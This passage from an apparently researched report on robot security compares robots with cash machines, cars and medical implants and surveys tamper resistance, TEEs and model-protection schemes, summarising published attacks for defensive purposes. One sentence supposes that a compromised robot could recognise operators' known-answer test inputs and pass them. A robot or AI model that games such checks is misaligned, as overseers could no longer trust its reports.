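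The terminals are now old, and their failure doesn't prove that today's certificates are worthless, but robot makers could easily repeat the mistake. A certified security chip might protect a robot's keys while the unencrypted model sits in ordinary memory next to it. The chip's certificate would be accurate, but the model would still be easy to steal. A robot's certificate should therefore cover the whole machine and state the attacker's budget it assumes, and ideally someone other than the maker should choose the evaluators.

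### Guard whatever can give orders

Like a cash dispenser, a robot's motors are powerful and carry out the commands a computer sends them. A maker that puts all its effort into protecting the AI model may overlook the simpler software that turns the model's decisions into movements, and an attacker who controls that software can move the robot without using the model.

As a partial solution, a robot's motor controller could, like the cash dispenser, use an authenticated link to accept orders only from an approved computer. In both machines, this fails if the approved computer is running the attacker's software, so the robot still needs a safety-rated controller or similar limits that the main computer can't change.

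Technicians need access to robots, as they do to cash machines. Ideally, that access should work on only one robot, expire after a limited time, and leave a record the technician can't erase.

### Where the comparison fails

Cash machines are bolted down. Criminals sometimes tear one out, but jackpotting crews usually work on the spot and have to finish before someone notices. Alarms and cameras are effective because police may be minutes away. They matter much less once a thief has carried a robot away, so we can learn little about protecting a stolen robot from evidence that alarms protect cash machines.

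Another difference is that a jackpotting crew leaves with banknotes it can spend the same day. In August 2025 one group allegedly took $529,000 from at least nine machines in Connecticut in ten days, according to Business Today's *What is ATM jackpotting?* (2026). Someone who steals a robot or copies its model usually has to find a buyer first, so the number of attacks on cash machines is a poor guide to how often people will attack robots.

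When thieves empty a cash machine, the owner loses money and soon notices. Banks therefore have a reason to pay for better locks, and they can compare the cost with their losses. Copying a robot's AI model removes nothing, so the maker may never find out. If someone tampers with a robot and it injures a passer-by, the victim is not the maker and may not be the owner. Robot makers may therefore spend less on security than banks do, even when the possible harm is greater, unless customers, courts or regulators make them spend more.

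## What do cars show about thieves and owners who alter the machine?

Cars resemble robots more than cash machines do, because a thief can drive a car away and an owner can work on it at home for years. Cheap electronic locks have greatly reduced car theft. Stopping owners from removing controls they find expensive or inconvenient has proved much harder. In the United States, owners have removed the pollution controls from hundreds of thousands of diesel trucks.

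### An electronic key against thieves

An *immobiliser* prevents a car from starting unless it detects the right electronic key. Before immobilisers, thieves could start many cars by hot-wiring them, which took little skill. The European Union required the device in all new passenger cars from October 1998. (Some lenders use a similar block, which they trigger remotely when a borrower misses payments.)

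The rule created a natural experiment, because whether a car had an immobiliser depended on when it was built, not on how likely thieves were to take it. Van Ours and Vollaard (2016) used it in *The engine immobiliser* to estimate that the device reduced car theft by 40%. Preventing one theft required fitting 34 cars at 50 euros each, a total cost of 1,700 euros, which is much less than most cars are worth.

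The 40% already accounts for thieves who switched to older cars. An earlier version of the study, van Ours and Vollaard's *The Engine Immobilizer* (2013), describes this effect in more detail, though its overall estimate was somewhat higher. It compared 24 car models on Dutch roads from 1995 to 2008, allowing for each car's age and the general trend in theft. A car with an immobiliser was 72% less likely to be stolen. Cars without one became about 26% more likely to be stolen once protected cars were on the market, although this figure is imprecise. Thieves couldn't see the device, but they could guess whether a car had one from its age, which Dutch number plates roughly show.

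Some thieves adapted to the immobiliser by first stealing the key from showrooms, coats in restaurants or the owner's home. Thieves took about ten years to find an electronic way around the immobiliser, and it required preparation and technical knowledge that a casual thief lacks.

Few owners would have bought this protection themselves. In a 2005 Dutch survey, almost 90% of car owners had no security device beyond what came with the car.

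### What happened to cars without one

The United States never required immobilisers, and Hyundai and Kia were slow to fit them. Immobilisers were standard on only 26% of their 2015 model lines, compared with 96% for all other makers combined, according to *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) by the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which analyses insurance claims from American drivers.

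Until 2020, owners of these cars made about as many theft claims as owners of other cars. Then videos showing how to steal them spread on social media. HLDI (2021) reported that theft claims for the two makes in Wisconsin were over 30 times higher in 2021 than in 2019. Nationally, their theft claim rate in the second half of 2023 was more than 11 times its level in early 2020 and more than eight times that of other brands, according to Autobody News.

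The weakness had been in some of these cars since the 2011 models, so a low theft rate showed only that thieves had not yet learned about it. The same could be true of robots today.

In February 2023 the companies began offering a software update that lets the car start only when a key is in the ignition. Owners also got a window sticker to warn thieves off. HLDI compared updated cars with eligible cars that had not had the update, through the end of 2024:

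| Type of insurance claim | Updated cars compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Any theft, including parts and contents | 46% fewer |
| Theft of the whole car | 52% fewer |
| Vandalism | 50% more |

HLDI suspects that the extra vandalism comes from thieves who break into an updated car, fail to start it and leave it damaged. If so, the lock prevents the theft, but the owner still has to pay for repairs.

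HLDI adjusted for the car's model, its location and the driver's age, among other things. But it could not assign the update at random, and owners who bother to get it may also park more carefully. IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* reported larger early reductions, of 53% in theft claims and 64% in whole-car thefts. The gap between cars with and without the update later narrowed, partly because thieves also lost interest in the cars without it. By December 2024, theft claims for all the eligible cars had fallen by about 70% from their peak in mid-2023, but at 10 or 11 a year per 1,000 cars they were still more than three times the average for all makes.

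By the end of 2024, about 40% of eligible cars had received the update. The count of eligible cars may include scrapped ones, but even among Hyundais that were still insured, the share was only 42% to 73%, depending on the state. A robot maker that can install a fix remotely has an advantage, provided the robot is online.

Hyundai and Kia's share of all American car thefts fell from 21% in 2023 to 14% in 2025, according to Carrier Management (2026). The Hyundai Elantra was still the most stolen model, with 21,732 thefts.

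### New routes for skilled thieves

Later cars have electronics that thieves can attack. Keyless entry lets a driver open and start the car with the key in a pocket, so a thief can attack the radio link between key and car instead of the lock. The car's computers exchange messages over internal wiring, and in some models a thief who reaches that wiring can bypass the immobiliser. Insurance Business' *Auto theft falls 23%, but tech crimes rise* reports that American thieves increasingly use electronic methods like these.

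Even so, thefts are falling. Americans reported nearly 660,000 stolen vehicles in 2025, the fewest in decades, according to FI Showroom's *Fewer Cars Disappeared Last Year* (2026). That was 23% fewer than in 2024, when thefts had already fallen almost 17%. The electronic methods have not stopped the decline so far, probably because they need equipment or knowledge that most thieves don't have. But they may matter more for expensive cars, which attract professionals, and advanced robots resemble those cars more than they resemble old Hyundais.

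### Owners who remove pollution controls

A car's owner has the key, so an immobiliser doesn't stop the owner from changing how the car works. American diesel pickups provide the best large-scale evidence of how often lawful owners remove a protective control when removing it benefits them.

These trucks have filters, catalysts and software that clean the exhaust. Removing this equipment is illegal, but some owners have it removed to avoid maintaining it or because they believe they will get more power or better fuel economy. *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), the US Environmental Protection Agency's review of its own investigations, estimates that owners had the controls completely removed from more than 550,000 trucks between 2009 and 2019, about 15% of the diesel pickups in that size class built with these controls.

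The EPA reached this figure by counting sales of the software that makes removal possible. Sellers normally lock each copy to a single truck, so the agency assumed that each sale meant one altered truck. It confirmed 352,109 altered trucks from sales records, or about 9% of the trucks. The rest is the agency's estimate of sales missing from its records, which involved a good deal of guesswork.

The agency says this count is not an estimate of how common tampering is nationally. The count omits 12 products for which the agency had no sales data, trucks whose owners altered only some of the controls, and every other kind of vehicle. In an EPA podcast (2023), the presenters say "no one really knows" the true rate, and mention one enforcement official's estimate that it could be as high as 40% of all diesel trucks. The 9% figure is much better supported, and it is already high for something that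 is illegal and costs money.

About half of the alterations took place by the time the truck was three years old, and over 85% by the time it was eight, so they were not mainly a way to keep worn-out trucks on the road.

The altered trucks will emit an estimated 570,000 extra tons of nitrogen oxides and 5,000 extra tons of soot and other particles over their lifetimes. In tests, a truck with all its emissions controls removed gave off 30 to 300 times as much nitrogen oxide as before. The EPA calculates that the added pollution is equivalent to putting more than 9 million more legal trucks on the road, although there were originally only about 3.8 million of these trucks. A small share of altered machines can do more harm than all the others together if the removed control was preventing a lot of harm.

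The trucks don't report the change either. The software usually overrides the built-in diagnostics, so no warning light comes on even when parts of the exhaust system are missing. A robot's own report that its safety limits are in place would be no more reliable if the owner had replaced the software that writes the report. (Remote attestation is meant to solve this problem, if the protected part of the chip holds up.)

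### A service industry for tampering

Few truck owners know how to rewrite engine software, but like the cash-machine crews, they could rely on a specialist somewhere else. The EPA traced the altered trucks to 45 products from 28 companies. *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern* (Reichley, 2026) describes one business that made $4.3 million in two years by remotely disabling the monitoring software on customers' trucks. It charged up to $4,500 per truck, so it must have altered at least 950.

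Federal enforcement has concentrated on sellers because a few companies supply many owners. In the few years up to late 2020, the EPA settled more than 70 cases covering over a million illegal devices. A robot maker or regulator might also focus on sellers, since a few dozen sellers are easier to find than half a million customers.

But this works only while a government wants to enforce the law. In January 2026 the Justice Department stopped all criminal prosecutions over these devices, although civil cases may continue (Guillén, 2026, *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions 'defeat devices'*). In July President Trump pardoned nine people convicted of such crimes, including the owner of the $4.3 million business, who had received a four-month sentence.

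In July 2026 the EPA also proposed dropping a control that the truck's own software enforces. Many diesel engines need a fluid to clean their exhaust, and if it runs out, the software gradually limits the engine until the driver refills the tank. Truckers have long complained that a faulty sensor can trigger the same slowdown. Eight environmental groups object in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026) that the change would encourage tampering and remove the main way to ensure compliance. They calculate that nitrogen oxide emissions from all heavy vehicles could rise by as much as 38% between 2027 and 2055 if just 2% of those vehicles ran without the fluid, a share they assumed rather than forecast.

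A robot designed to work badly after tampering gives its owner a reason not to tamper with it. But if it also works badly when a part fails, even honest owners have a reason to tamper.

### Drivers who don't want to be watched

Some owners tamper with controls that protect themselves, as well as with pollution controls, which mostly protect other people. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, checks that the driver's hands are on the wheel and warns the driver if they aren't. A company sold a product called Autopilot Buddy to defeat this check and advertised it as a "nag reduction device".

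In June 2018 NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, ordered the company to end all marketing and sales in the United States and to certify by the end of the month that it had done so, according to the agency's *CONSUMER ADVISORY* (2018).

That did not end the trade. Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Safety Defeat Device Only Works On U.S. Market Teslas* reports that several online retailers sell newer hardware that partly disables Tesla's driver monitoring. The hardware reportedly doesn't work on cars built for other countries. If that is right, Tesla already knows how to build a car that resists these products, and American buyers are getting weaker driver monitoring.

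There seems to be no public count of drivers who use such devices, so their use can't be compared with the diesel figures. It does show that some people will pay to remove a safety check even when it protects them as well as others.

Skilled owners can also extract a car's most valuable software. In 2023, researchers from the Technical University of Berlin reported extracting protected code and data from a Tesla driver-assistance computer in a laboratory. Their work showed that a maker can't count on keeping software secret once customers have the hardware.

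### What regulators ask of car makers

UN Regulation 155, which took effect in 2021, is the main international rule on car cybersecurity. The European Union has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. The United States does not take part in the approval system behind it.

Before selling a new type of car, the maker must show an approval authority that it has assessed the risks, protected the car in proportion to them and tested the protections. It must also keep watching for attacks after the cars are sold, and report to the authority at least once a year.

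An annex lists threats that the maker has to consider, including several that involve physical access: adding unauthorised electronics to a car, replacing genuine parts with altered ones, misusing the access that mechanics need, and copying the maker's software. The annex also covers mileage fraud, which owners and sellers commit far more often than strangers do. It requires measures to prevent and detect unauthorised access as a defence against hardware tampering.

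The regulation sets no minimum strength for these measures, such as the time, budget or number of cars an attacker must need to defeat them, so two makers could both comply with very different levels of protection. Makers can respond to new attacks without waiting for a new rule, but buyers can learn little from a car's approval about how long it would resist someone who had it in a garage. The regulation covers road vehicles, so it does not apply to a humanoid or a robot dog.

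### A lock for thieves and limits for owners

An electronic lock that kept a robot from moving without its owner's key would probably deter most thieves who want to use or resell the robot. The parts would be cheap, since the robot already has a computer and a radio. The evidence from cars suggests that makers should include the lock as standard from the first model, because few owners will add one later and thieves will look for robots that lack it. The lock would not stop someone from reading the robot's storage, because that doesn't require the robot to move.

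The same lock doesn't stop an owner from removing a safety limit. As a made-up example, suppose a warehouse has 100 robots, and each loses five minutes of work an hour by slowing down near people. Removing the limit would give the owner the work of about eight extra robots for free. Many truck owners have removed filters for a smaller gain.

We can't use the diesel figures to predict how many robot owners would tamper. Nobody can trace a case of asthma to one pickup, but a worker with a broken arm knows which robot hit them and may sue its owner. The risk of a lawsuit should make companies more careful where the danger is obvious. It will deter them less where a safety limit prevents a rare accident, because an owner can run altered robots for years without seeing any harm and conclude that the limit was unnecessary.

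A maker can reduce the temptation to tamper by making the limit less of a nuisance. With better sensors, for example, the robot would slow down only when someone is in the way. Where the job allows weaker motors, the motors themselves would limit the robot, so tampering services could not sell a simple file that removes the limit.

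## What do medical implants show about locking a device that must stay reachable?

Medical implants such as pacemakers have to reject commands from strangers but give quick access to an emergency doctor who has never met the patient, because locking that doctor out could kill the patient. Researchers have been proposing ways to do both since at least 2008, but most of the proposals give up some security for access, or some access for security.

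### A doctor without a password

A pacemaker sends small electrical pulses to a heart that beats too slowly. An implantable defibrillator detects dangerous heart rhythms and stops them with a shock. Doctors check and adjust both with a *programmer*, a special computer that communicates with the implant by radio.

Suppose a patient with an implanted defibrillator arrives unconscious at a hospital abroad. The doctor may need to read the implant's records, change its settings or turn off its shocks during surgery, but the patient can't give anyone the password. The hospital could ask the manufacturer for it but might not get an answer in time. A bracelet with the password printed on it may be lost or read by a stranger. If every programmer, the device doctors use to adjust implants, contains the same key, the doctor gets access at once, but so does anyone else who obtains a programmer.

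*Absence Makes the Heart Grow Fonder* (Denning, Kohno and Fu, 2008) proposed a device that the patient wears, such as a wristband. The implant accepts only approved programmers while the patient has the device on, but accepts any programmer once emergency staff take it off. If the wristband is lost or broken, the patient is less secure but can still be treated. An attacker could also pull it off, though a conscious patient would notice. This is probably the right choice for an implant, because patients have medical emergencies far more often than anyone tries to attack them.

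### The first public attack on a defibrillator

The first public demonstration of an attack on an implantable defibrillator was also in 2008. In *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*, Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues studied a commercial Medtronic model in a laboratory, outside any patient. Using radio equipment at very short range, they read the patient's name and diagnosis stored on it, turned off its treatments, and made it deliver a shock that can cause a deadly heart rhythm.

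The researchers also proposed three defences that take no power from the implant's battery. Replacing a battery usually means surgery, so a security check that ran on it would shorten the implant's life, and an attacker could drain it just by making requests over and over. Their prototype instead ran on energy from the incoming radio signal, in the same way as a contactless bank card:

- **Warning.** A tiny buzzer alerts the patient that someone is trying to communicate with the implant.
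- **Authentication.** The implant sends the programmer a random number, and the programmer has to use a secret key to compute the right reply. Only then does the main part of the implant respond.
- **A key the patient can feel.** The implant sends a temporary key as a faint vibration. A programmer can pick it up only very close to the body, and the patient can feel that it is happening.

The researchers put the prototype in a bag of bacon and minced beef to imitate a human chest, and could still hear and feel the signal from outside. The prototype was separate from the defibrillator, so the test did not show that a finished implant would work equally well.

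The vibrating key suits emergencies best, since the doctor only needs to be close to the patient. The authentication design depended on a master key in every authorised programmer, so the key is only as safe as the least well-guarded programmer.

### Programmers on the second-hand market

In 2017, Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts of the security company WhiteScope published a study of pacemaker systems from four manufacturers. They were able to buy programmers second-hand, even though manufacturers are supposed to control who has them.

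The programmers did not require a doctor to log in or check that the pacemaker belonged to a patient of the same clinic. Any of them could reprogram any compatible pacemaker from the same manufacturer. This is convenient in an emergency, but the manufacturer was relying on unauthorized people not getting a programmer. The four programmers also contained more than 8,000 known flaws in software from outside suppliers. It is unclear how many of these an attacker could use, but they show that the manufacturers had not kept the software up to date.

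Rios and Butts also found real patients' medical data, unencrypted, on equipment they had bought. A hospital that resells an implant programmer can expose its own patients' data and give the buyer a tool that works on other patients' implants. A robot company could have the same problem when a repair shop closes and sells its service equipment.

### A repair that carries its own risk

In August 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved new firmware for about 465,000 Abbott (formerly St. Jude Medical) pacemakers in the United States. According to ICS-CERT's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), a US government advisory, a highly skilled attacker near the patient could bypass the pacemakers' authentication and send commands, or drain the battery.

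The update made the pacemakers require authorisation from any device that tried to communicate with them. Patients had to go to a clinic to get it. During installation, the pacemaker ran for about three minutes in a backup mode that paced the heart at a steady 67 beats a minute.

BioSpace's *FDA Recalls 465,000 St. Jude Medical Pacemakers Over Hacking Fears* (2017) reprints the FDA's notice, which lists how often the company's earlier firmware updates had gone wrong. The last column shows how many of the 465,000 pacemakers would be affected at those rates.

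| Problem | Rate in earlier updates | Expected number in 465,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Update incomplete, old firmware reloaded | 0.161% | about 750 |
| Settings lost | 0.023% | about 107 |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | about 14 |

Nobody knew of a patient harmed through the flaws. If attackers would otherwise have harmed one patient in 100,000 (an invented number), the update would have prevented about 5 attacks and disabled about 14 pacemakers. It could still have been worthwhile, because staff can help when a pacemaker fails in a clinic, while an attack could happen anywhere. For patients who can't live without pacing, the FDA suggested doing the update where staff could provide a temporary pacemaker. It left the decision to doctors and patients, and advised against removing the pacemakers as a precaution, since surgery has its own risks.

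Many patients did not get the update promptly. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25% received it at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures. But at a rate of 0.003%, a complete failure would occur only about once in 33,000 updates, so most studies would be too small to include one.

A robot maker has less reason than a pacemaker maker to delay a firmware fix. A pacemaker has to keep working during the update, while a robot can install new firmware when it is parked with nobody nearby and go back to the old version if something fails.

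### When the safe mode is the danger

Boston Scientific's pacemakers have a Safety Mode, a simple backup meant to keep the heart beating when the pacemaker detects a serious fault in itself. In some models, a battery problem could trigger this mode unnecessarily. According to *Safety of a pacemaker mode intended to protect patients* (2025), the company said in 2023 that the mode could pause pacing for about 20 seconds, and reported three deaths among patients who depended on their pacemakers.

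A pacemaker holds back its pulse when it senses that the heart has beaten on its own. In Safety Mode, these models sense electrical activity over a wider area, so they can mistake a signal from a nearby muscle for a heartbeat and hold back a pulse the patient needs.

In March 2026 Boston Scientific announced software that stops the battery problem from triggering Safety Mode while patients go about their lives, according to Walter's *Boston Scientific pacemakers recalled again*. The software was later found to have "unintended behaviors", Walter's *FDA details Class I recalls for more than 1 million pacemakers* reports. The company says these don't affect treatment and still recommends installing the software.

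No attacker was involved in these deaths. But an attack, a false alarm and a weak battery can all put a machine into the same backup mode, so engineers need to test that mode as thoroughly as normal operation.

### Patients who wanted the flaw

In June 2019 Medtronic recalled 11 older models of its MiniMed insulin pumps, used by about 4,000 American patients, according to RAPS, an association of specialists in medical regulation. Someone nearby could have changed a pump's settings to give too much insulin or none, according to the FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019). Medtronic could not fix the pumps with an update, so the FDA recommended replacing them. No patients were known to have been harmed.

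Two months before the recall, Sarah Zhang reported in *The Atlantic* that some patients were looking for these older Medtronic pumps second-hand. People with type 1 diabetes have to adjust their insulin day and night, and some had worked out how to automate this with a glucose sensor and a small computer that sends instructions to the pump. Most newer pumps rejected such instructions, but the weakness that worried the FDA allowed the older models to accept them.

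The patients had good reason to want automation. In a 2022 trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Burnside and colleagues gave some of 97 children and adults an automated system based on free software that patients had developed. After 24 weeks, the people using it spent more than three hours longer each day in the healthy blood sugar range than the comparison group, a difference of about 14 percentage points. This supports automating the doses, but the trial used another company's newer pump, so it doesn't show that the old Medtronic pumps were safe. In May 2019 the FDA had warned about a patient who received an insulin overdose while using unauthorised equipment to automate doses.

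For these patients, the recall offered better security but meant giving up a treatment they had chosen. Medtronic pointed American patients to its MiniMed 670G, which automated part of the dosing itself. The 670G had a weakness too. The FDA's *Cybersecurity* page records the agency's September 2022 warning that someone nearby might gain access to pumps in that series, though only while the patient was pairing the pump with other equipment.

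In 2023 the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, an app based on one of the patients' own designs. Patients could in principle have the automation without an insecure pump, if a pump maker let the app control its product. They had needed the flaw to give their own computer permission to control the pump, and a manufacturer can provide a way to do that without giving strangers access.

### Has anyone attacked a patient?

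No one is publicly confirmed to have harmed a patient by hacking an implant or insulin pump. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (Menon, 2026) counted 18 FDA warnings about medical cybersecurity from June 2013 to January 2025 and rated 17 of them high severity. The FDA says it knows of no injuries or deaths from attacks in these cases, and of no device in clinical use that anyone deliberately targeted.

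The FDA depends largely on reports from manufacturers, hospitals and patients, and an attack could look like an ordinary malfunction or the patient's illness. A few attacks could have gone unnoticed, but probably not a large number, so the record is decent evidence that such attacks are rare. It is weaker evidence about the risk from a single wealthy attacker with a particular victim in mind. Former US vice president Dick Cheney said in 2013 that his doctor had disabled the wireless function of his defibrillator for fear of assassination.

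Manufacturers' office networks are a more familiar target. A cyber incident at Boston Scientific on 25 August 2026 disrupted manufacturing and shipping, according to the American Hospital Association. Clinics temporarily could not activate remote monitoring for new patients, but the company said that implants and existing monitoring kept working. Boston Scientific announced on 8 September that activation was working again (*Cardiac Device Remote Monitoring Activation Capability Restored*, 2026). If the implants had needed the company's servers to work, the same incident would have been a medical emergency.

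### What US law requires

Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets security requirements for medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. According to the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, a manufacturer seeking approval must:

- submit a plan for finding and fixing flaws after the device is on sale, including how it will handle reports from outside researchers
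- design and maintain the device so as to give "reasonable assurance" that it is secure
- provide fixes on a regular schedule, and as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks
- list the device's software components, including those from other suppliers.

The requirements apply to applications submitted from 29 March 2023 onwards, according to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. An older device comes under them only if the manufacturer makes a change that needs a new review. Implants last for years, so many patients will still have one that never had to meet them.

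The law doesn't mention physical tampering or emergency access, and it doesn't specify how much time or money an attack should take. The FDA's guidance is more specific, though manufacturers don't have to follow it. The latest version (FDA, 2026) recommends seals that show whether someone has opened a device, and a design in which breaking into one device can't reveal other devices' keys. It also advises manufacturers to weigh benefits against risks before letting a device change its normal behaviour in response to a suspected attack.

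Section 524B would cover a surgical robot that met its definition, but not a warehouse robot or a household humanoid, even if either one could injure someone just as badly.

### Stopping a robot without hurting anyone

The FDA's advice about weighing risks matters for any robot that supports a person or a heavy load. Suppose a care robot is lifting a patient out of bed when a sensor detects that someone has opened the robot's case. The robot may drop the patient if it cuts power to its motors, or leave the patient stuck in the air if it freezes. It should lower the patient and then stop accepting new tasks.

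The robot can erase its secret keys immediately, as long as it doesn't need them to finish the movement. Designers should therefore separate erasing secrets from stopping the motors. A false alarm would then require the owner to get the robot serviced but would not injure anyone.

Emergency access should be easier to arrange for robots than for implants. A doctor may need detailed control of a pacemaker, but a firefighter only has to stop a robot and free anyone trapped under it. A stop button and a manual joint release can make this possible without a password or any access to the software or AI model. Vandals could also press the button, but that is an acceptable risk for most civilian robots.

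Robot owners may also have good reasons to get around a control, as the pump users did. Someone who eats with the help of a robot arm may want it to come closer to their face than the maker allows. A maker could let owners adjust such settings within tested limits, so that they don't have to look for a flaw. But the pump users mostly risked their own health, while a robot with altered limits may hit a visitor who never agreed to the change. (Whether owners should have a legal right to alter and repair their robots is a wider question.)

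An implant also has its wearer's body to protect it, which no robot has. An attacker has to get close to the patient to use most of the known flaws, and can't open the implant without surgery. A vibration or buzzer may also alert the patient to an attack. But the body protects only the unit inside it, and researchers can study another unit on a bench, as Halperin and colleagues did.

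## How well does tamper resistance work?

Good tamper resistance can stop most thieves from extracting a robot's secrets, and it makes extraction slow and expensive for the rest. Nobody has shown that it can protect a large AI model from a well-equipped laboratory with several robots to practise on. Most designs guard a small area that holds keys, while the model runs on a much larger chip with weaker protection.

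### Three aims and four levels

"Tamper resistance" is a loose name for three different aims. A *tamper-evident* device shows that someone has opened it, for example by a broken seal. A *tamper-resistant* device is hard to open. A *tamper-responding* device detects an intrusion and erases its secrets.

Which of these protections helps depends on who has the robot. An owner who gets a robot back from a renter or repairer can check a seal, but a seal doesn't protect against a thief who keeps the robot. Erasing the secrets works even if the maker never sees the robot again. A strong case mainly delays an attacker, which is most useful if sensors can trigger erasure before the attacker gets through.

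The main American standard for this kind of protection is FIPS 140-3. It covers *cryptographic modules*, the chips or boxes that store keys and encrypt data. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote it for equipment that federal departments use. atsec (2019), a company that tests products against the standard, and AMD's *Physical Security* describe the physical requirements at each of its four levels:

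| Level | What the module needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | An opaque cover that shows signs of tampering |
| 3 | A strong case or coating, and sensors on covers and doors that trigger immediate erasure of unprotected secrets |
| 4 | Sensors around the entire enclosure, and protection against fault injection |

Level 3 modules must also either have built-in protection against abnormal conditions, such as the wrong voltage or temperature, or pass rigorous tests of how they behave in those conditions. Level 4 modules must have the built-in protection. A maker that claims its module resists side-channel attacks needs only documents to support the claim at levels 1 and 2, but needs tests at levels 3 and 4.

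Certificates issued under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard, moved to a historical list on 21 September 2026, according to Entrust's *What Is FIPS 140-3?*. A robot maker that still advertises one is relying on an outdated test.

NIST calls the levels "qualitative". A buyer can use them to rank modules, but not to estimate how much money, how much time or how many captured robots an attack would take. A certificate also covers only the module, so a robot with a level 4 chip could still leak its model, much as the certified payment terminals leaked PINs.

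### What happens when a protected robot starts

In a well-protected robot, each safeguard depends on the one before it. The first is a secret key that the maker burns into the chip's *fuses* at the factory. Fuses are tiny parts of the chip that can be written only once. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues, 2026) describes burning a key into the fuses of an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a computer made for robots and similar machines. Only software inside the chip's trusted execution environment (TEE) could read the key.

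With secure boot, permanent code in the robot's chip checks the signature on the first program it loads at startup. That program then checks the next one, and so on until the whole system is running.

The model sits in ordinary storage in encrypted form, so a thief who removes the storage gets a useless file. In Vandenberghe and colleagues' system, the TEE uses the fuse key to calculate a second key, which decrypts the model. The maker can therefore change this second key even though the fuses are permanent.

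A more cautious maker keeps the last key on a server, which releases it only after remote attestation. The maker can then withhold the key from a robot that its owner has reported stolen. But Vandenberghe and colleagues left attestation out because some devices have to start without a connection.

Attestation also provides only limited evidence of what a robot is running. Oesch and colleagues point out that a report covers one moment, and that a correct model in storage doesn't prove the robot used it for a later decision. A report on the main processor doesn't cover a separate AI chip attached to it. They suggest that operators also send the robot occasional test inputs with known answers, although a compromised robot may recognise the tests and answer them correctly.

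The last safeguard is for the module to destroy its keys when sensors detect that someone has opened the case. This is much faster than erasing the model, since the key in Vandenberghe and colleagues' system is 16 bytes long and a large robot model takes up gigabytes. Fuses are awkward for storing such a key because they are permanent, so devices that respond to tampering often keep it in memory that needs constant power from a small battery. Cutting the power erases the key, but an honest owner also loses it if the battery runs down.

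Each safeguard can fail even if the one before it works. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) describes 11 old start-up programs for ordinary computers, all signed by Microsoft, with flaws up to a decade old. Attackers could use them to get past secure boot because the signatures were still valid. A signature shows that someone once approved a program, so a maker has to cancel its approval of old versions when it finds flaws in them.

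A more recent flaw was in the start-up code itself. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) reported a flaw in EDK II, an open-source project on which most server firmware is based. The flaw can let an attacker bypass secure boot, and Google's AI found it independently, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). Programmers have fixed the shared code, but Anthropic expects that the fix could take months to reach machines already in use. Nvidia's Jetson computers also use start-up code based on EDK II, though that alone doesn't show that the flaw affects them.

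### Why a TEE can't hold the whole model

Putting all of a model inside the TEE is the obvious way to protect it while it runs, but a TEE on a small device usually has little secure memory. Vandenberghe and colleagues tried to run a small image-recognition model in theirs, but the ordinary version of the program, at about 15 megabytes, was too big to load. The robot model OpenVLA is roughly 900 times that size.

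The image-recognition model ran after it was converted to a different software format, but it could use only one processor core at a time and not the graphics chip that normally does the heavy calculations for AI. A large robot model would be far too slow under those conditions.

Designers therefore split the model. A system called DarkneTZ keeps selected layers of the network in the TEE and leaves the others outside, where anyone who controls the rest of the device can read them. The designers assumed that the model would be much less useful to a thief without the protected layers.

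TEESlice, a later project, showed why that assumption can fail. Companies often start with a public model and train it further on their own data. A thief can download the same public model and combine it with the exposed layers to work out much of what the TEE was hiding. Oesch and colleagues conclude that designers should choose what to hide based on what the attacker already knows, not on which layers are easiest to protect.

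This problem probably applies to many robots. Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, for example, builds on Google's freely available Gemma models, so a thief would know a lot about the model it started from.

TEESlice separates the model's public and private parts before training. The public part stays outside the TEE, because a thief gains nothing by stealing it, and everything the company adds goes inside. This would suit a robot whose maker has added a small adapter to a free model. It would help less if the maker had retrained the whole model, because the private part might again be too big for the TEE.

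Another approach leaves the whole model outside the TEE but scrambles some of its weights, and keeps the instructions for unscrambling them inside. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) describes a scheme that scrambles only 0.002% of the weights, or 140,000 in a model with 7 billion. Later research found that the scrambled weights stood out from the others, so a thief could find and replace them. Scrambling every weight is generally safer, but most schemes that do so slow the model down a lot. *MirageNet* proposes a faster one, though it assumes that nobody can get into the TEE.

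Some designs can give a false impression of secrecy because they protect something other than the model's weights. In Slalom, the TEE sends the heavy calculations to a fast, untrusted chip and checks the answers. It can also hide the input, such as a camera image, from that chip. But the weights are still exposed on that chip, so Slalom doesn't stop anyone from copying the model.

Researchers have also built models that work properly only on a device with the right secret key. In one case, others later used the locked model and its answers to recover information about the key, without reading it from the device. Locking a model to its hardware may therefore stop only attackers who copy the file without studying the model.

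### Attacks that makers don't promise to stop

Chip companies developed server TEEs mainly to protect data from other software on the same machine, including software the operator controls, rather than from someone who can open the machine. In 2025, researchers broke the TEEs in Intel and AMD servers through physical access to the memory. Two of the attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, needed equipment that cost less than 1,000 dollars. TEE.fail also let attackers forge the signed reports that attestation depends on.

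Intel and AMD replied that these products aren't meant to prevent such attacks. Chip makers often take this position. When researchers used light to read protected data from another AMD chip family, AMD called the attack "outside of the threat model" (Kovacs, 2026). Vandenberghe and colleagues also exclude side channels, fault injection and other invasive physical attacks, and name TEE.fail and Battering RAM as examples.

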